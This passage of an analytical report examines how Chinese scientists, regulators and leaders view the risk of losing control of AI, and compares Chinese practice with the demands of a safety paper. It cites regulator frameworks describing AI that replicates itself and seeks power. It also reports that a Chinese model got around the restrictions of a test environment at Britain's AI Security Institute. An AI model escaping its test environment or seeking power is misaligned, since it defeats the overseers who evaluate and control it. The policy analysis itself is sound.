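The number of Chinese signatories grew from four at Ditchley Park to about fifteen in Shanghai less than two years later. Besides professors, they have included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, who both signed in Beijing. A co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, signed in Shanghai. But these people had also accepted an invitation to a meeting on AI safety, so the longer list has the same bias as the shorter one.

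Zheng Nanning is a useful case because he is not on the IDAIS lists from 2023 to 2025. He is an AI scientist who briefed China's top leaders in April 2025. That July, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. Xue described the same danger to People's Daily a year later.

Other senior figures are less worried, or worried about a more distant future. Wen Gao, a leading computer scientist, warned of catastrophe in 2021 but said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence was distant. Eric Xu of the technology company Huawei doubted in 2026 that Chinese models were advanced enough to run into such risks. Neither position rules out an eventual AI catastrophe, but someone who thinks the danger is far off, or is a problem for American laboratories, has little reason to support costly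 precautions in China today. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by contrast, called for preparations to begin at once.

China's scientific societies have taken a cautious middle position. Sixteen of them, in fields including computer science, automation and AI, issued a joint initiative in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control, but the risks it highlights, as listed by China Daily, include algorithm abuse, false information, privacy leaks and model manipulation, none of which is a route to extinction. The English reports also leave it unclear which kind of protection the societies want, since China Daily writes of "safety" and Xinhua of "security", and Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both.

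In 2024, Wasil and Durgin described the Chinese experts who voice existential concern as an "influential minority", which is still a reasonable description. Finding out how large that minority is would require a survey of Chinese AI researchers chosen without regard to their opinions. Surveys of the general public are a poor substitute. In his speech on the digital economy, Xue cites a national survey of scientific literacy in which Chinese citizens were broadly positive about AI, and better-educated people and those in more digital occupations were more positive still. These results don't show that experts are unworried. Xue himself is positive about AI but ranks loss of control as its most worrying risk, and a survey of whether people welcome AI would record only his optimism.

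## From the scholars to the Chinese state

A minority of worried experts can shape policy if officials listen to them, and three of the paper's four China-based authors are well placed to be heard. Xue chairs the expert committee on AI governance that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Gao sits on it. Singer and colleagues describe Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Yao's influence comes more from his reputation, and Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Yao moved to Tsinghua in 2004 after thirty years at American universities, and created the "Yao Class" there, a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups.

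CnAISDA gives Yao and Xue another channel to the state. It launched in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, and brings together Tsinghua, state-backed centres such as the Beijing Academy of AI, and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, but unlike the British and American institutes, which are government bodies, it showed few signs in mid-2025 of testing companies' models.

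CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but call its exact relationship with the government unclear. They think its loose structure suits the Communist Party, which can draw on many institutions without putting any of them in charge of AI safety. When Yao or Xue speaks for CnAISDA, he has more standing than a private professor, but he doesn't speak for the government.

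### Which came first

The paper came too late to have prompted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the idea of human control was in Chinese policy before either. In September 2021 Xue's committee issued ethical norms for AI, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's initiative used almost the same words two years later.

The committee may therefore have influenced Xi, though the paper could not have. Sheehan thinks the initiative echoes the norms, which were soft law from a single ministry until the top leadership adopted their language. If Sheehan is right, Xue was advising the government to keep AI under human control well before he co-authored the paper.

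Similar wording does not prove influence, though. Party leaders had for years called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology, but Xi's drafters could have adapted that slogan without looking at the committee's norms. Advisers also learn which themes officials like, so the government may have influenced the scholars too.

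The paper could have contributed to later statements. Singer and colleagues think prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate concern at home by taking part in foreign meetings and statements, such as the Bletchley summit and the one-sentence warning about extinction. The paper probably helped in the same way, but nobody could separate its effect from those of the other meetings and statements of 2023.

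### What officials have said about losing control

In July 2024 the Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy every five years. Their decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" but did not name the dangers. Sheehan points out that the phrase appears in a passage on disasters and public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. The leaders therefore seem to have had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The official explainer makes this less clear because it mentions jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

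Two months later, in September 2024, an AI safety framework released under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China was much more specific. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

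Most of that list also appears in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". But Western researchers had discussed these dangers for years, and the paper's account doesn't include self-awareness, so the overlap doesn't show that the drafters borrowed from the paper.

In September 2025 the regulator released an expanded framework. It added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it seeks power, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. In a commentary on the regulator's website, experts explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. This comes close to the paper's warning about extinction, but it is the experts' interpretation, not the framework's text.

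In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the phrase probably refers more to an agent that misbehaves during a task than to one that seizes power.

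That July, Xi himself told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In August a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

The Chinese government has said repeatedly, and at the highest level, that people could lose control of AI, but it has said much less about extinction.

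### The two meanings of anquan

The most detailed case against reading Chinese statements this way comes from the China Media Project. It argues that Western readers see *anquan* in a Chinese document and assume it means what they mean by safety. Its main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the standards' list of 31 main risks.

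The standards also set out how companies must test for these risks. A developer must compile at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Developers must file a model with the regulator and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China.

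The rules seem to have an effect. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 had helped to draft these standards, so the China Media Project concludes that the pledge probably uses "safety" in the same political sense. This is a good reason to distrust any argument that relies only on the word *anquan*. It is a weaker objection to arguments based on the 2024 and 2025 frameworks, because they describe an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control, which is a safety concern however one translates *anquan*.

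The standards are stronger evidence against the claim that China acts on the risk. A company can't launch a chatbot in China until it has dealt with political content, but in mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no binding safety requirements for the most advanced models. Some CnAISDA members do test for catastrophic risks, by checking, for example, whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

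Economic growth also competes with safety for the leaders' attention. Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party slogan, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Singer and Sheehan (2025) found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the government has shifted its emphasis back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how it sees China's economy and technological position. If they are right, warnings about loss of control over AI could have less influence when the leaders feel China is falling behind.

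State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026 that doesn't mention human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). His first concern is that deepfakes and influence operations could destroy social stability, and his second is cyberattacks. He also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

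Chen's job is to protect the state from spies and subversion, so he would probably have written about these threats whatever his colleagues thought of rogue AI. Still, the essay makes it hard to argue that the whole leadership fears extinction.

### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

The day before Chen's essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the AI industry to slow down. In response, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script".

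Amodei had asked for more than a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on remote access to data centres abroad. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian countries allowed, and he named the Chinese Communist Party as the chief rival. Chinese state media described this as a plan to hold Chinese companies back and then write the world's AI rules without China. Some observers nevertheless concluded that China had rejected cooperation on AI safety altogether.

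Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that officials were responding mainly to the attack on China. Earlier events support this. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government commented only when the proposal came with export controls. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay also came out twelve days before Xi was due at the White House, when officials had more reason to comment on anything to do with the United States.

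A government can fear losing control of AI and still reject a plan like Amodei's. Under his terms, China would lose access to chips at once and would then have to trust American companies to use their lead well. Chinese officials would probably refuse whether they were terrified of rogue AI or thought the danger was invented, so the refusal is weak evidence of which view is more common in Beijing.

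The Global Times also quoted experts who said that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one are both trying to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). If the newspaper treats every American position as containment, its hostility is a poor guide to how the Chinese government would respond to an offer without chip controls.

Outside the state media, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said in conversation that they were increasingly worried and interested in slower development as one response. But the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing", and whether better terms would change China's answer is unknown because nobody has yet offered them.

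### The paper's demands and Chinese practice

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" made specific demands, which can be compared with what China does.

| Demand | Status in China | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of AI R&D budgets for safety and ethical use | Unknown | Sheehan found that leading Chinese companies had published little safety research by 2024 |
| Registration of models | Partly met | China Media Project: developers must file a model before launching it |
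| Outside audits | Partly met | The Straits Times: standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments |
| Safety cases | Absent in mid-2025 | Singer and colleagues: no binding safety requirements for the most advanced models |
| Readiness to license the most capable systems | Partly met | China Media Project: a model must meet the regulator's standards before launch |
| Readiness to halt development | Unknown | The Straits Times: the 2026 guidelines tell developers to block misbehaving agents, which is a different power |
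| If-then commitments by companies | Partly met | Sheehan: Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 |

China has not fully met any of the seven requests. The budget request is marked unknown, but it is probably unmet too, since Zhang would be unlikely to keep asking for a minimum of 10% if Chinese companies and funders already spent a third.

Rating licensing as "partly met" is generous. The paper called for licensing the development of models, whereas China's filing rule applies when a company launches one, and the tests put political content first. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. But through the filing system, China already has a regulator that can keep a model off the market. If the government decided to test for self-replication or help with weapons, it could add those tests to a procedure that companies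 already follow.

The power to halt development is harder to judge. Few people doubt that the Chinese state could stop a company if it wanted to. But the paper proposed halting development in response to worrying capabilities, and that requires somebody to measure them first.

Chinese models already show behavior that regulators can measure. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This weakens Eric Xu's argument that Chinese models are not yet capable enough to pose such risks.

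### The talks with the United States

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he urged at the White House on 24 September that AI stay under human control, while President Trump resisted restrictions, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Ten days earlier, Trump had written that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the United States needed.

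The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). But in statements on 26 September, both sides said that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). The White House named the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

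Bessent, who had attacked the Sanders panel in April, was now promoting cooperation. He said the dialogue would share methods of testing AI and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan had thought this kind of narrow technical cooperation possible in 2024, and compared it to how the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

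Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

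These talks are better evidence of official concern than a speech at home, because Xi raised human control with a president who had little interest in it. They are weak evidence of action, because an incident line requires almost nothing of China, and a government that cared only about its place in global rule-making would want one too.

On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. In the accompanying article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that could delay companies in both countries and cost them money, so China's response would be a better test of its concern than the incident line.
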